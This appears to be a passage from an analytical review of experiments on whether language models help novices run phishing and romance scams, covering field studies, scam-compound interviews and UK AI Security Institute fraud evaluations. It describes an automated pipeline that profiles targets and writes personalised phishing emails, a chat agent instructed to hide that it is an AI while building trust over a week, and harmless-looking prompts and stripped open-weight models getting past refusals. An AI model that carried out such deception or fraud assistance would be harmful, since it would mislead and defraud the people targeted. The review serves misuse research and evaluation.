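The third experiment, reported in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), tested emails written by ordinary chatbots on older people. Heiding and Lermen worked with Reuters journalists and recruited 108 volunteers through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club, both in California. The volunteers agreed to take part in a behavioural study about emails. Each received one to three emails, and anyone who clicked a link went straight to a page explaining the study.

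Twelve of the volunteers (11%) clicked, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen call these people "compromised", but no one gave away a password or any money. At least one of them was at risk from real scams, though. Reuters (2025) interviewed an 85-year-old retired doctor who had clicked on an offer of discounts. The previous Christmas, he had given his card details to a real scammer, but his bank blocked the charge.

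The click rate per email was much lower than the 11% rate per person, because most volunteers received several emails. The researchers sent 268 emails, and 12 (4.5%) worked. As a benchmark, Reuters offers a finding by the security company Proofpoint that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails its clients sent to their employees succeeded. Proofpoint counted emails, so its figure should be compared with the 4.5%, which is slightly lower. Comparing it with the 11% makes the chatbots look almost twice as effective as ordinary phishing tests. Employees and retired people differ in many ways, so even the per-email comparison is weak evidence about the chatbots.

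The study had no control group and no emails written by humans, so it shows that chatbot emails can get some older people to click, but not whether the chatbots made the emails any better. It can't rank the chatbots either. Meta AI's emails got eight of the 12 clicks, and those from ChatGPT and DeepSeek got none, but Reuters points out that the study wasn't designed for this comparison. The study used only nine different emails, so a chatbot's result depended heavily on whether it had written about discounts or a less interesting topic.

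Heiding and Lermen think their figure may be too low, because people who know they are in a study about emails and then get several unusual ones within days may be more careful than usual. That seems plausible, but while the university recruits also knew that emails were coming, they expected marketing tailored to them, so a well-tailored email was what the researchers had promised. This could have raised click rates in 2024, and more for the personalised emails than for the adapted spam.

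The 2024 emails drew on a profile of each recipient, while the 2025 example printed in the paper was a general offer of free coffee with only the recipient's name filled in. The drop from 54% in 2024 to 11% in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that AI phishing got worse or that older people are harder to deceive. A beginner with a chatbot and a list of addresses would probably write something closer to the coffee offer.

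### What each group stands for

In the 2024 results, the control emails had a success rate of 12%, while the AI and expert emails each had a rate of 54%. Because the control emails don't represent the work of unaided novices, the 42-point difference doesn't measure how much AI helps an unskilled attacker, and the results don't show that AI closes the whole gap between novices and experts.

Heiding and colleagues adapted the control email from spam in their own inboxes, rewording it until email filters let it through. (The preprint's introduction says the control emails came from online databases, but its methods section also says inboxes.) A spammer of unknown skill wrote the original to send to strangers in bulk, whereas a novice in a trial would know something about the targets and try to deceive those specific people.

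The control email's offer was also unattractive. It invited a "Dear Researcher" to a $320 workshop, while the expert email offered students a position as a research assistant. A beginner who knew that the recipients were students could easily have thought of offering them a job. The control email may also have been out of date. The printed version advertises a workshop starting on 1 February 2024, whereas the expert email gives a deadline of 15 November 2024. If the researchers sent both as printed at around the same time, the workshop had finished months before the control email went out. Even so, the control email's click rate was higher than the researchers' prediction of below 5%.

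The 2023 control email was similarly a published example of a real scam, and it got clicks from 19% of recruits. The difference between 12% and 19% could be due to chance, but a control email's success clearly depends on which scam the researchers pick.

The experts in 2024 were the researchers themselves. They wrote one email for the whole group, using the V-Triad and the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principles of persuasion. The email came from a supposed researcher at a well-known university and implied that places were limited. This was sensible for a group of students and researchers, but the experiment therefore compared individually tailored AI emails with one general human email. About 40% of the survey responses in the two AI groups cited personal details as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group. The AI may therefore have been worse at writing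 than the experts and made up for it with better research.

Two of the researchers acted as the human in the loop. They changed the text of 48% of the emails, mostly by altering a word or two, and corrected the research behind 8%. The emails they reviewed got 14 clicks, the same number as the unreviewed ones. This suggests that expert edits helped little, although the data would also fit a benefit of 20 percentage points. The result doesn't show how a beginner's edits would affect the emails.

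The 2025 study came closest to testing amateurs with chatbots. Reuters says its reporters used the chatbots to write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. The reporters presumably had no background in fraud, but they were working with a phishing expert and may have known more about scams than most people. None of the reporters wrote emails without a chatbot, so the study can't measure uplift even if they count as novices.

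### Does automation remove the need for skill?

Heiding and colleagues argue that AI makes highly personalised phishing possible at scale without human expertise in targeting. If so, the lack of a novice group might not matter much, because a novice would only have to start the tool.

The evidence is fairly strong that a novice who was given the finished tool and left its emails unedited would get roughly the same results as the researchers did, at least with similar targets. The tool found the right person and useful information in 88% of cases, and its emails got about as many clicks as the expert one. The human-in-the-loop group also supports this, because if experts barely improve the emails, the person running the tool doesn't need to be an expert.

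The researchers go further and say that the value of human skill "reverses" once AI is available. This refers to profit per hour, which falls when someone spends time checking emails, even though the checked emails did no worse.

The argument is weaker for a novice who doesn't have the tool, because much of the skill went into building it. The researchers compared several models, chose the one whose emails seemed most convincing, and tested their instructions extensively. The automated group's emails therefore drew on a good deal of expert knowledge, even though no expert worked on them individually. In 2023, the combined method also depended on someone who knew the V-Triad well enough to judge GPT-4's drafts, although the paper says it reduces the knowledge an attacker needs.

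The journal version estimates that a motivated person with intermediate programming skills and a basic knowledge of prompting could build a similar tool in the same 260 hours. It adds that downloading an open model and prompting it isn't enough to produce an automated system for phishing at scale. Models that write code have improved a lot since 2024, so a beginner might now get one to do much of the programming, but none of the three experiments tested this.

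Even with a finished tool, the attacker would have to find suitable targets. The recruits were all connected to universities, so the researchers could write one set of instructions for that audience. If a novice used the same tool on factory workers or pensioners, it might produce implausible invitations to join research projects, and the novice would need some judgement to notice the problem and change the instructions.

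## Field experiments with thousands of recipients

With about 25 recipients per group, Heiding and colleagues couldn't tell whether AI emails were much better or much worse than expert ones. Organisations that test their own staff can include thousands of people, which lets researchers measure an email's click rate to within about a percentage point. These tests provide the best evidence on whether a cheap tool can take over personalising phishing emails, though again no novices took part.

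The most useful field experiment took place at TU Braunschweig, a German university, where Czybik and colleagues sent staff personalised and generic emails, some written by language models and some by people. In their review of earlier work, they list three larger field tests, by Weinz and colleagues (36,699 participants), by Sniegowski (23,743) and at another university (9,129, discussed below). All three used templates and didn't tailor emails to individual recipients.

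### Four kinds of email

Czybik and colleagues collected staff email addresses from public web pages, as an outside attacker would, and guessed others from common names. Of the university's 7,741 employees, 4,010 had an address that led to public information about them. The other 3,731 could receive only generic emails.

Most of the people with public information (3,310) got an email from an automated tool, which worked in four steps:

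1. It searched Google for the address and downloaded the first five results. A small model, Llama 3.2, extracted whatever concerned the owner of the address. Pages that contained the address itself got extra weight, to avoid mixing up people with the same name.
2. DeepSeek-R1 combined the extracts into a profile.
3. Phi-4 read the profile and picked the most suitable of 12 invented senders, who belonged to organisations such as academic conferences or training programmes.
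4. A version of Phi-4 wrote the email. The researchers had trained it further on fictitious examples from GPT-4o, because small models often produced badly structured emails.

The tool used only small models that anyone can download and run. Czybik and colleagues chose them because a careful attacker might not want to leave traces with a company like OpenAI, and because the university had strict privacy requirements.

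A senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote personalised emails to 100 randomly chosen people, spending five minutes on each person's web pages and two minutes writing. The researcher used the same invented senders as the tool.

The remaining employees got one of two generic emails. The researchers adapted one, a password-reset message about the university's file-sharing service, from an earlier training exercise. The other, an invitation to a staff survey, was the best of three drafts by GPT-4o. All the emails were part of the university's mandatory awareness training, so staff did not consent individually, but they got a general warning a week before the first email.

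| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by the tool | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | 9.4% to 11.5% |
| Personalised by the expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 17% to 34% |
| Generic, by GPT-4o | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% | 3.0% to 4.7% |
| Generic, by a human | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% | 3.3% to 5.1% |

(Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for the tool because they divide its clicks by the number of emails sent. Their other three rates use emails delivered.)

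The Braunschweig expert did best by a wide margin. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved, reports the same result. AI and experts tied in the Harvard experiment, but the two comparisons were quite different. The Harvard experts wrote one email for everybody, while the Braunschweig expert wrote a new one for each person. The Harvard tool also used much stronger models and started from details that the recipients had supplied. One person wrote all 100 of the Braunschweig emails, so they can't represent experts in general.

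### Almost triple, or less than double?

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation by a model "almost triples" the click rate, and elsewhere they give a factor of 2.74. BIFOLD gives a factor of 2.4. The figures differ because they come from different comparisons:

| Factor | Personalised emails | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| 2.74 | 10.8% (tool and expert together) | 3.9% (both emails) |
| 2.7 | 10.0% (tool) | 3.7% (GPT-4o's email) |
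| 2.4 | 10.0% (tool) | 4.1% (human's email) |
| 1.8 | 10.4% (tool) | 5.9% (both emails, only people with public information) |

BIFOLD doesn't explain its figure, but the third row matches it. The paper also uses 2.4 for a different comparison, the expert's lead over the tool. The factor of 2.74 is the least suitable measure of what the tool can do, because it also includes the expert's 24 clicks.

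The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, is the fairest comparison. The tool wrote only to people with public information, whereas most of the generic emails went to people without any. Among recipients of generic emails, 5.9% of people with public information clicked, compared with 3.6% of those without. The researchers anticipated this problem and sent generic emails to 600 people with public information as a check, but they didn't use that check in their headline figures.

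The tool's emails got 4.5 more clicks per hundred than generic ones (95% confidence interval about 2 to 6.5), and their click rate was less than double the generic rate. Compared with GPT-4o's generic email alone, the difference was 3.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval that reaches zero.

Even the fairer figure may not measure personalisation alone, because the emails also differed in subject. The tool's emails were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. If university staff like conference invitations, a generic invitation might have done nearly as well as a personalised one. Testing this would require a third generic email on the same subjects as the tool's.

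The choice of generic email matters too. Two templates that the university had used in 2024 got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, both higher than the rates for the new templates. A trial with thousands of recipients can measure one template's click rate very precisely, but not how well generic phishing works overall.

### When more information didn't help

Czybik and colleagues divided the tool's recipients into three groups by the length of their profiles. The click rate was 12.7% for short profiles, 12.1% for medium ones and 6.3% for long ones, although the researchers had expected long profiles to produce more convincing emails.

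The extra clicks from personalisation came almost entirely from people about whom the tool had relatively little information. Among people with short or medium profiles, 6.0% clicked on a generic email, and personalisation roughly doubled that rate. Among people with long profiles, 5.5% clicked on a generic email, and personalisation added less than a percentage point.

The researchers think that the tool handled long profiles badly. It put facts straight into the email when it had only a few, but when it had many, it paraphrased them and drifted towards vaguer subjects. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the differences are small. For example, 70% of emails based on long profiles shared few or none of the profile's main words, compared with 65% for short profiles. That difference seems too small to have halved the click rate.

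Another possible explanation is that people with long profiles are often established academics, who get fake conference invitations every week. They may recognise that trick without being more careful in general. If so, a tool that wrote to them about something else might fool more of them.

### What three cents buys

The cost of $0.03 per email covers the searches ($20) and about 50 hours on a rented graphics processor (about $100), divided among the 4,010 emails the tool generated. It excludes web domains, the mail server and the researchers' time. It also excludes the work of reading every email before sending it, which led the researchers to remove four.

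The expert needed seven minutes per email, and the tool needed 45 seconds. At the US wage of $34.55 an hour used in the Harvard analysis, the expert's time cost about $4 per email and $17 per click, compared with about 30 cents per click for the tool. The tool would take 41 hours to write to 3,310 people. In that time, the expert could write about 355 emails and get 86 clicks, whereas the tool got 330.

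Whether the attacker should care depends on how many clicks they need. If one is enough to break into an organisation, and each person decides independently, the chances of getting at least one click are roughly as follows:

| Number of targets | Generic email | Tool | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 67% | 94% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Personalisation helps most when there are few suitable targets, such as the handful of people who can approve payments. But with so few targets, an attacker has time to spend seven minutes on each, and the expert's emails worked better. The tool is probably most useful against hundreds or thousands of people when each additional victim is worth something, as with stolen bank logins.

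Czybik and colleagues argue that their click rates are a lower bound, because they used weak models and warned staff in advance. Stronger models would probably raise the rates, since ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models in a small trial with volunteers. The effect of the warning is less clear, since it probably lowered click rates for the generic emails too and might have left the ratio unchanged. The university also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which a real attacker couldn't arrange. That may not have mattered much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

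### Emails from a colleague's account

*Lateral phishing* means sending deceptive emails from inside an organisation, usually through an account the attacker has taken over. In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested it on the roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university, comparing emails written by a language model with emails by communications professionals. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), reports that the study ran for 11 months.

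The university's phishing-test system recorded who opened an email, who clicked and who went on to enter login details. Entering login details is much closer to the harm than clicking is. Overall, Bethany and colleagues found the model's emails as effective as the professionals'. The two sets of emails did about equally well when they seemed to come from a supervisor's compromised account, but the model's did significantly better when they referred to current events at the university. Students who worked for the university were the most likely both to click and to enter their details.

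The researchers tested only a handful of templates, so the choice of topic also affects the results. If a professional chose a dull event for the "current events" email, the model's email would do better in that comparison no matter how well the professional usually writes.

The supervisor result may also be due more to the apparent sender than to the writing. Most people open a message from their boss, and an average email from that account could do as well as an excellent one. In a questionnaire, 34 employees who had entered their details named the sender's identity, along with relevance and urgency, as a main reason. Bethany and colleagues also cite an analysis by Ho and colleagues of 113 million emails from 92 organisations, which found that most real lateral phishers used generic text and still took over additional accounts.

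The human writers here were communications professionals. Some may have no experience of social engineering and so could count as novices under the definition used here, but unlike typical beginners, they write persuasive messages to staff for a living. A model that matches them would probably write better than most beginners. For lateral phishing, though, a beginner's main problem is getting into the first account, and a well-written email is useful only after that.

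### The Brigham Young figures

Two much smaller studies from Brigham Young University have had more press attention than either field experiment. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) reported in September that AI messages fooled people 28% of the time, compared with 21% for human ones, and that students had sent the messages to participants. KSL described the outcome as clicks on a scam link.

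The figures come from *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, the 25-person pilot with printed cards, published in August 2026. They show what participants said they would do, since nobody received a text message or clicked on anything. The study also tested an old model. According to the Daily Herald, the research began about three years ago, and the researchers didn't record which version of GPT-4 they used.

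KSL also reported that messages mentioning a coworker were 2.3 times more likely to get a click than messages from a generic organisation. That figure can't come from the pilot, which didn't test coworkers' names. It probably comes from *Engineered Persuasion*, another study by members of the same team, but if so, it meant something different there.

In that study, people said they would open the link in 47.3% of messages that mentioned a coworker and 31.0% of messages from a department or organisation, a ratio of 1.5. The paper's closest figure to 2.3 is an odds ratio of 2.29 for the most detailed messages compared with the least detailed. People said they would open the link in 43.0% of the most detailed messages and 31.9% of the least detailed, a ratio of 1.35.

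An odds ratio is larger than a ratio of percentages when the outcome is common. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 43.0% becomes 0.75 and 31.9% becomes 0.47, a ratio of 1.6. The published figure is higher still because the statistical model estimates the change for a given person, allowing for some people being much readier to click than others. All of these figures again measure stated intentions.

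### What makes a pretext fit

*Engineered Persuasion* is more useful for explaining why some personal details work. It recruited 180 working adults in the US, who gave their name, workplace, job title and responsibilities, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail:

| Details available to GPT-4o | Would open the link |
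|---|---|
| Workplace | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 43.0% |

Only the last level differed clearly from the first. Names, titles and duties may add little because people know strangers can look them up, but fewer outsiders would know who is working with whom on what.

How an email used the coworker's name also seems to matter. In 300 of the 358 most detailed emails, an invented person mentioned the coworker, and 47.3% of these emails would have got a click. The other 58 came from a department or from a named person who didn't mention the coworker, and the published percentages imply that only 12 of them (21%) would have got a click. GPT-4o chose the sender itself, so other features of the emails could explain the gap, and 58 emails are too few to be sure of its size. Still, having the details clearly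 wasn't enough to make an email convincing.

Participants also explained their choices. About two thirds of their comments on personal details were favourable, usually because the email described something they do at work. The rest mostly concerned details that were wrong or vague. One email asked for lesson plans from someone who doesn't write any, and another mentioned a team that didn't exist. The least convincing feature was the use of email for something that would normally arrive another way, such as through Microsoft Teams or by phone, and 58 of the 62 comments on this were negative.

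These results seem to conflict with those from Braunschweig, where people with long profiles clicked least, but the two studies obtained and used personal details differently. Here the participants supplied the details themselves, so the details were accurate, and GPT-4o was instructed to use all of them. The Braunschweig tool had to find facts on web pages and could leave out the best ones. Together, the studies suggest that a few correct details about current work are more effective than a long biography.

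More detail also changed what people chose to do when they didn't open the link. Among these responses, reporting the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of detail to 28% at the highest, while deleting it rose from 14% to 20%. If people behave this way at work, personalised phishing could stay undetected for longer even when it gets no more clicks.

### From the researchers' tool to a novice

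The Braunschweig experiment shows that software can now find a person's details and write to them for a few cents, but nobody measured what an unaided novice would achieve with the same targets.

The published rates suggest that an unaided novice who spent seven minutes on each person would probably have a success rate between that of the generic emails (about 6%) and that of the expert (24%). A novice who just ran the tool would get about 10%. If the unaided rate were 6%, the uplift would be 4 points. If it were 15%, the tool would lower the novice's success rate by 5 points, though it would let them send far more emails. It is therefore unknown whether the tool would raise or lower a novice's success rate, but it would almost certainly save time.

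Novices may well be nearer the top of that range than one would expect. *Engineered Persuasion* cites *SpearSim*, a simulation in which people who received more information about their targets deceived more of them. Finding out what someone works on and mentioning it doesn't take much training, though doing it 3,000 times is laborious.

It is also unclear whether a novice could build the tool. Czybik and colleagues call their workflow straightforward to implement, and they published the prompts. But they withheld the code and say that doing so makes misuse "not trivial". A programmer would probably find the workflow simple, but a beginner would have to discover, for instance, that one small model chose a valid sender in only 9% of cases while another did so every time, and that the model writing the emails needed extra training.

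Maroni (2026) built a similar system for a master's thesis in computer science. The system works out who owns an email address, collects public information, chooses a subject and writes the email. One student can therefore build such a system, but a student with several years of programming training and three academic advisers does not represent a typical beginner well.

Running the tool takes other skills too. The researchers sent their emails through a commercial platform for phishing tests, whose developer added features for the study. They also invented senders with matching web domains, chosen to appeal to university staff. A novice with different targets would have to make those choices again, as with the Harvard tool.

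Some novices, however, have knowledge that the tool lacks. A former employee knows who works with whom and whether the office uses email or Teams. With a few such facts and an ordinary chatbot, they might write a better email than a tool that draws on five web pages, though no published experiment has tested this.

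## A week-long test of romance-scam conversations

The field experiments described so far tested single emails, but a romance-baiting scam can take months of daily messages. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested whether a language model could win people's trust over a week of conversation. The researchers also interviewed people who had worked in scam compounds, the secured sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups run many of these scams.

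The researchers divide the scam into three stages. In the *hook*, scammers message many strangers and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. In the *line*, they spend weeks or months building trust. In the *sinker*, they persuade the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. The experiment simulated the line and ended with a harmless stand-in for the sinker.

### One human and one model

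The researchers recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer agreed to chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One of the two was actually a language model, which the researchers revealed only at the end. Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished.

The human operators were university recruits who had six hours of training and feedback from a pilot, and they did the chats as part of their regular work. They were better prepared than novices as defined here, but far less prepared than experienced scammers.

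Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers drew from real scammers' playbooks and victims' chats. The model began with small talk about food, work and hobbies. On the fourth day it pretended to have a fever to get sympathy, and on the fifth it mentioned helping a friend improve a productivity app. On the last day it asked the participant to download and review the app. The human operator recommended a puzzle app instead.

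Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the agent's messages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each day's chat so that the agent could refer back to it. Other software split long replies into short ones, added typos, delayed answers by a few minutes and restarted the conversation after a long silence. A single instruction made the models hide that they were AI. The researchers asked models from three companies five direct questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers revealed that they came from an AI. A novice could therefore easily get a model to pose as a person, but would still have to build or buy the rest of the system.

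### What 22 people can show

Before learning about the deception, participants rated how far they agreed with statements about each partner:

| Scale | What it covers | p-value for the model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Feeling closer, happier or less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Expecting the partner to keep promises | 0.076 |
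| Online trust | Feeling comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the four scales | 0.007 |

The model scored higher on every scale. If the differences between each person's two ratings follow a bell curve, a p-value of 0.007 with 22 people implies that about three quarters of them trusted the model more than the human. This is reasonable evidence that participants liked this agent better than these human operators. The model's lead was clearest for warmth and weaker for reliability, which probably matters more to someone deciding whether to invest.

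Other writers usually quote the result that 46% of participants complied with the model's request and 18% with the human's. The researchers don't give the counts, but with 22 participants the closest match is 10 people for the model and four for the human. The 95% confidence intervals are 27% to 65% for the model and 7% to 39% for the human.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* calls this difference significant but doesn't report a test. Since everyone received both requests, a test should compare the number of people who complied only with the model to the number who complied only with the human. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, six people complied only with the model and nobody complied only with the human, which gives a p-value of 0.03. If one person complied only with the human, the p-value is 0.07, and if all four did, it is 0.18. The paper's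 public files cover a separate test of content filters, not the conversations, so outsiders can't work out which value is right.

Clustering adds to the uncertainty, because the researchers don't say how many operators there were. If four operators shared the 22 participants and the intracluster correlation was 0.2, the human compliance rate would be about as precise as one from 12 independent participants.

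The ten withdrawals could also affect the results. The researchers attribute them to a lack of time or interest and treat them as unrelated to the study, but a participant might lose interest because a partner is boring or unconvincing. Counting all ten as refusals lowers the compliance rates to 31% and 13%.

### Was it the model or the request?

The partners promoted different apps for different reasons, so the pretext may explain part of the difference in compliance. The model had set up its request two days earlier with a story about helping a friend, and it asked only for a small favour, a review of the app. The other partner promoted a puzzle app, which is easier to ignore. Giving both partners the same request, or swapping the apps halfway through, would have avoided this problem.

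The model was also available all day and tried to restart the conversation when it could, whereas the operators were doing a job and presumably had evenings off. Participants sent between 70% and 80% of their messages to the model. Some of the extra trust may therefore come from attention rather than skill at persuasion. That attention still helps an attacker who lets a model run the conversation alone, but a novice who pastes replies from a chatbot would lose much of the advantage because they need sleep and are limited by their typing speed.

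The request was easy to accept. Participants knew they were in a university study and were told in their instructions that the partners would introduce themselves as part of the study team. Installing an obscure but harmless app for a member of that team takes much less trust than sending savings to a stranger. The researchers argue that their participants were probably harder to deceive than typical victims because they were more familiar with technology. That may be true, but even people who are good at spotting scams have little reason to look for one in a university study.

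The researchers acknowledge that the compliance rates don't predict financial losses. They also required daily chats, so the experiment couldn't measure how many strangers would have stopped replying on the first day. The test also lasted only seven days. The model apologised when it forgot a participant's name, but apologies might not keep working over three months.

After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, which a real victim would not be told, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one. The researchers attribute this to hindsight, since few participants had expressed doubts earlier and nearly all of those had accepted the model's excuses. But participants who saw no difference between the partners should have been right only half the time, so a week of chatting evidently gave them clues. Targets in the Brigham Young pilot, who saw only single messages, did little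 better than guessing.

The experiment supports the claim that a well-built agent can hold a week-long conversation and earn at least as much trust as lightly trained beginners. The researchers similarly conclude that models "may match humans" in building emotional trust. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, citing the 46% and 18% as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators. None of the operators was an experienced scammer or used a language model, so the experiment did not measure how the agent compares with experts or how much a model helps novices.

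### How compounds train beginners

The interviews are more useful for understanding what unaided novices are like in practice. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level scammers, most of whom traffickers had forced into the work. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five scam victims. For safety, they took notes instead of recording the interviews. They found many of the insiders through charities and survivor networks, so people still working in compounds by choice are probably underrepresented.

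The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar in detail. About 87% of its staff, or some 260 people, handled the hook and the line. The remaining 13% dealt with the sinker, management, money laundering and technology. The 87% figure comes from this one division, although the abstract presents it as a share of scam labour in general. This split of work seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described the same kind of handover to senior staff.

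New workers don't need experience. They get scripts to copy and paste, training in how to provide "emotional value", and a persona with prepared answers. One trafficking survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details. Team leaders answer questions and punish people who miss their quotas. The organisation also supplies things a lone beginner would struggle to get, such as purchased identities for social media accounts and a fake investment platform, which one insider said cost a little over $200.

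This changes what a trial should use as its baseline. Suppose a beginner working alone brings 2% of contacts to the point of investing, while a beginner in a scam compound, with a playbook and a supervisor, brings 10%. A model might teach the lone beginner much of what the playbook covers and raise their rate to 8%, but raise the compound worker's rate only to 11%. The uplift would be 6 percentage points for the lone beginner and 1 point for the compound worker. A trial whose unaided arm has only web search measures the lone beginner's uplift and could greatly overstate what a syndicate gains. To study syndicates, researchers would need to give both arms the same scripts and supervision.

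The uplift could also be larger in a compound if the model supplies something the playbook can't, most obviously the ability to communicate in the victim's language. A script is of little use to someone who can't understand the victim's replies. One worker told the interviewers, "I do not speak a single word English", and said ChatGPT was much better than Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. The fair comparison is still with ordinary translation software, which this worker could have used before.

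### Helping workers or replacing them

From late 2024, the researchers asked specifically about AI. All 34 insiders interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers mainly used it to translate messages, polish the tone of their drafts and write replies from a pasted chat history. In all three uses, a person still ran the conversation. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described more automated methods, such as generating opening messages or having one worker use a model to chat with several victims at once.

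Nobody reported a compound that had handed over the whole trust-building stage to a model. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than model access. *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that extends the interviews to 2026, reports that the standard uses of ChatGPT are still tone, translation and drafting. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar pattern among banned accounts, with groups, including an apparent scam network in Cambodia, adding AI to their existing ways of working. A few months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) called it unusual that another Cambodian network had combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot.

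The week-long experiment therefore tested a use of language models that scam compounds hadn't adopted, and omitted the use that every insider described in the later interviews. Adding a third kind of partner, a trained operator who drafts replies with ChatGPT, would have shown how much the model helps the people who now run these conversations.

An uplift study can measure how much a model helps a novice, but there is no assisted novice when the model replaces the worker and runs the conversation itself. The syndicate only needs to know how much it costs to prepare each victim for the sinker, so it may prefer a model that is worse than its workers if the model costs less per victim.

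Suppose a worker costs a syndicate $500 a month and holds 30 conversations, 10% of which produce a victim ready to invest. The syndicate gets three victims at about $167 each. A model that succeeds in 5% of conversations, at $5 per conversation, would cost $100 per victim, so the syndicate would save money by switching even though the model succeeds half as often. At $20 per conversation, the model would cost $400 per victim, and the worker would be cheaper. If the model were 2.5 times as successful as the worker, as in the experiment, it would be cheaper than the worker at any price below about $42 per conversation.

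These figures are invented, but they show why the insiders' point about cost may not hold for long. The price of using a model of a given quality has been falling, and police raids make it riskier to keep hundreds of workers in one place. The researchers think full automation of the early stages is inevitable. That is a forecast, and syndicates that have already paid traffickers for their workers may be slow to change, but cheaper models and the risk of raids give them reason to automate.

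Automation could also let small groups run scams that now take hundreds of people. These groups would still have to find victims, and they would need someone who could carry out the sinker. Insiders consistently said that syndicates give this stage to their most skilled staff, who have to improvise when a victim resists, operate the fake platform and launder the money.

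## The UK AI Security Institute's fraud tests, which rate answers instead of attackers

Researchers can also estimate uplift without recruiting attackers or deceiving anyone. They ask a model the questions an offender might ask and grade how much each answer adds to what a web search would turn up. If the answers add little, the model probably doesn't help offenders much. The method is cheap, and researchers can repeat it for each new model. It also covers parts of a crime that click rates don't measure, such as avoiding detection. Its main weakness is that it doesn't test whether people can use the answers.

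In February 2026, Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute applied this method to fraud. Their paper, *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, tested 14 models on romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a fraudster poses as the head of a company.

### Twelve prompts and two scales

The researchers wrote fixed sequences of 12 prompts for each crime. Each sequence follows the crime through six stages: planning, gathering information, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. The prompts represent offenders who are individuals without technical skills, individuals with them, or organised groups. Some sequences are openly criminal, while others make each request look harmless. Experts from law enforcement and government checked that the prompts were realistic.

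This produced 20,088 evaluations, which an automatic grader scored on two six-level scales. *Actionability* measures whether an offender could use the answer directly. *Information access* measures whether the answer gathers information better than a basic web search. A refusal scores 1, and an answer roughly equivalent to a basic search scores 2. The researchers developed the scoring rules with law enforcement experts, who also scored some answers.

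The grader's actionability scores correlated strongly with human ratings, but agreement on information access was weaker. When high scores are rare, even a good grader's mistakes can make up a large share of them. In these tests, 5.6% of answers scored high for actionability. If the grader wrongly gave high scores to 2% of the poor answers, about a third of those high scores would be mistakes.

### What the answers scored

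On actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 2 or below, and 5.6% scored 4 or above. On information access, 67.5% scored 2 or below. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the institute's blog post about the tests, concludes that text-based models currently provide "limited operational uplift for fraud".

*UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026), from the news service MLex, says that the models posed the same level of risk as a basic internet search, but the blog post says this only about most answers. By the scale's definition, nearly a third of answers gathered information better than a basic search would, though few of them contained anything ready to use.

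The choice of model mattered most. Two of the 14 models had open weights, which anyone can download, and had been altered to remove their safeguards. Their answers scored 4 or above on actionability 22.5% of the time. When the prompts looked harmless, the predicted average score was 3.26 for one of these two, a small version of Llama 3.1, and 1.45 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The blog post says that the high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The published figures don't seem to support this. The researchers ran several models at more than one reasoning setting, for a total of about 30 versions. If each version answered the same number of prompts, the two models stripped of safeguards supplied only about a quarter of the answers that scored 4 or above on actionability. Even if Mistral's two ordinary open-weight models had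 done as well as the stripped ones, the four together would account for about half. Stripped models were much more likely to give a useful answer, but a good share of the useful answers apparently came from models with ordinary safeguards.

Harmless-looking prompts raised the average score by 0.86 levels on actionability and 1.20 on information access. The effect was largest for identity theft, where the prompts were more technical. Models refused almost all the openly criminal versions of these prompts but often answered the harmless-looking ones. The gap was smaller for romance scams and CEO impersonation, partly because models were slightly more willing to answer openly criminal prompts. The researchers suggest that the boundary between legitimate and harmful requests is less clear in social engineering, which makes it harder for safeguards to block only the harmful ones.

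The type of offender made little difference. Converted from the paper's statistical model, the odds of a higher actionability score differed by a factor of about 1.4 between the most and least helped profiles, compared with about 17 for the framing of the prompts and more than 100 for the choice of model. The researchers conclude that models respond mainly to what someone asks for and much less to how sophisticated the person seems.

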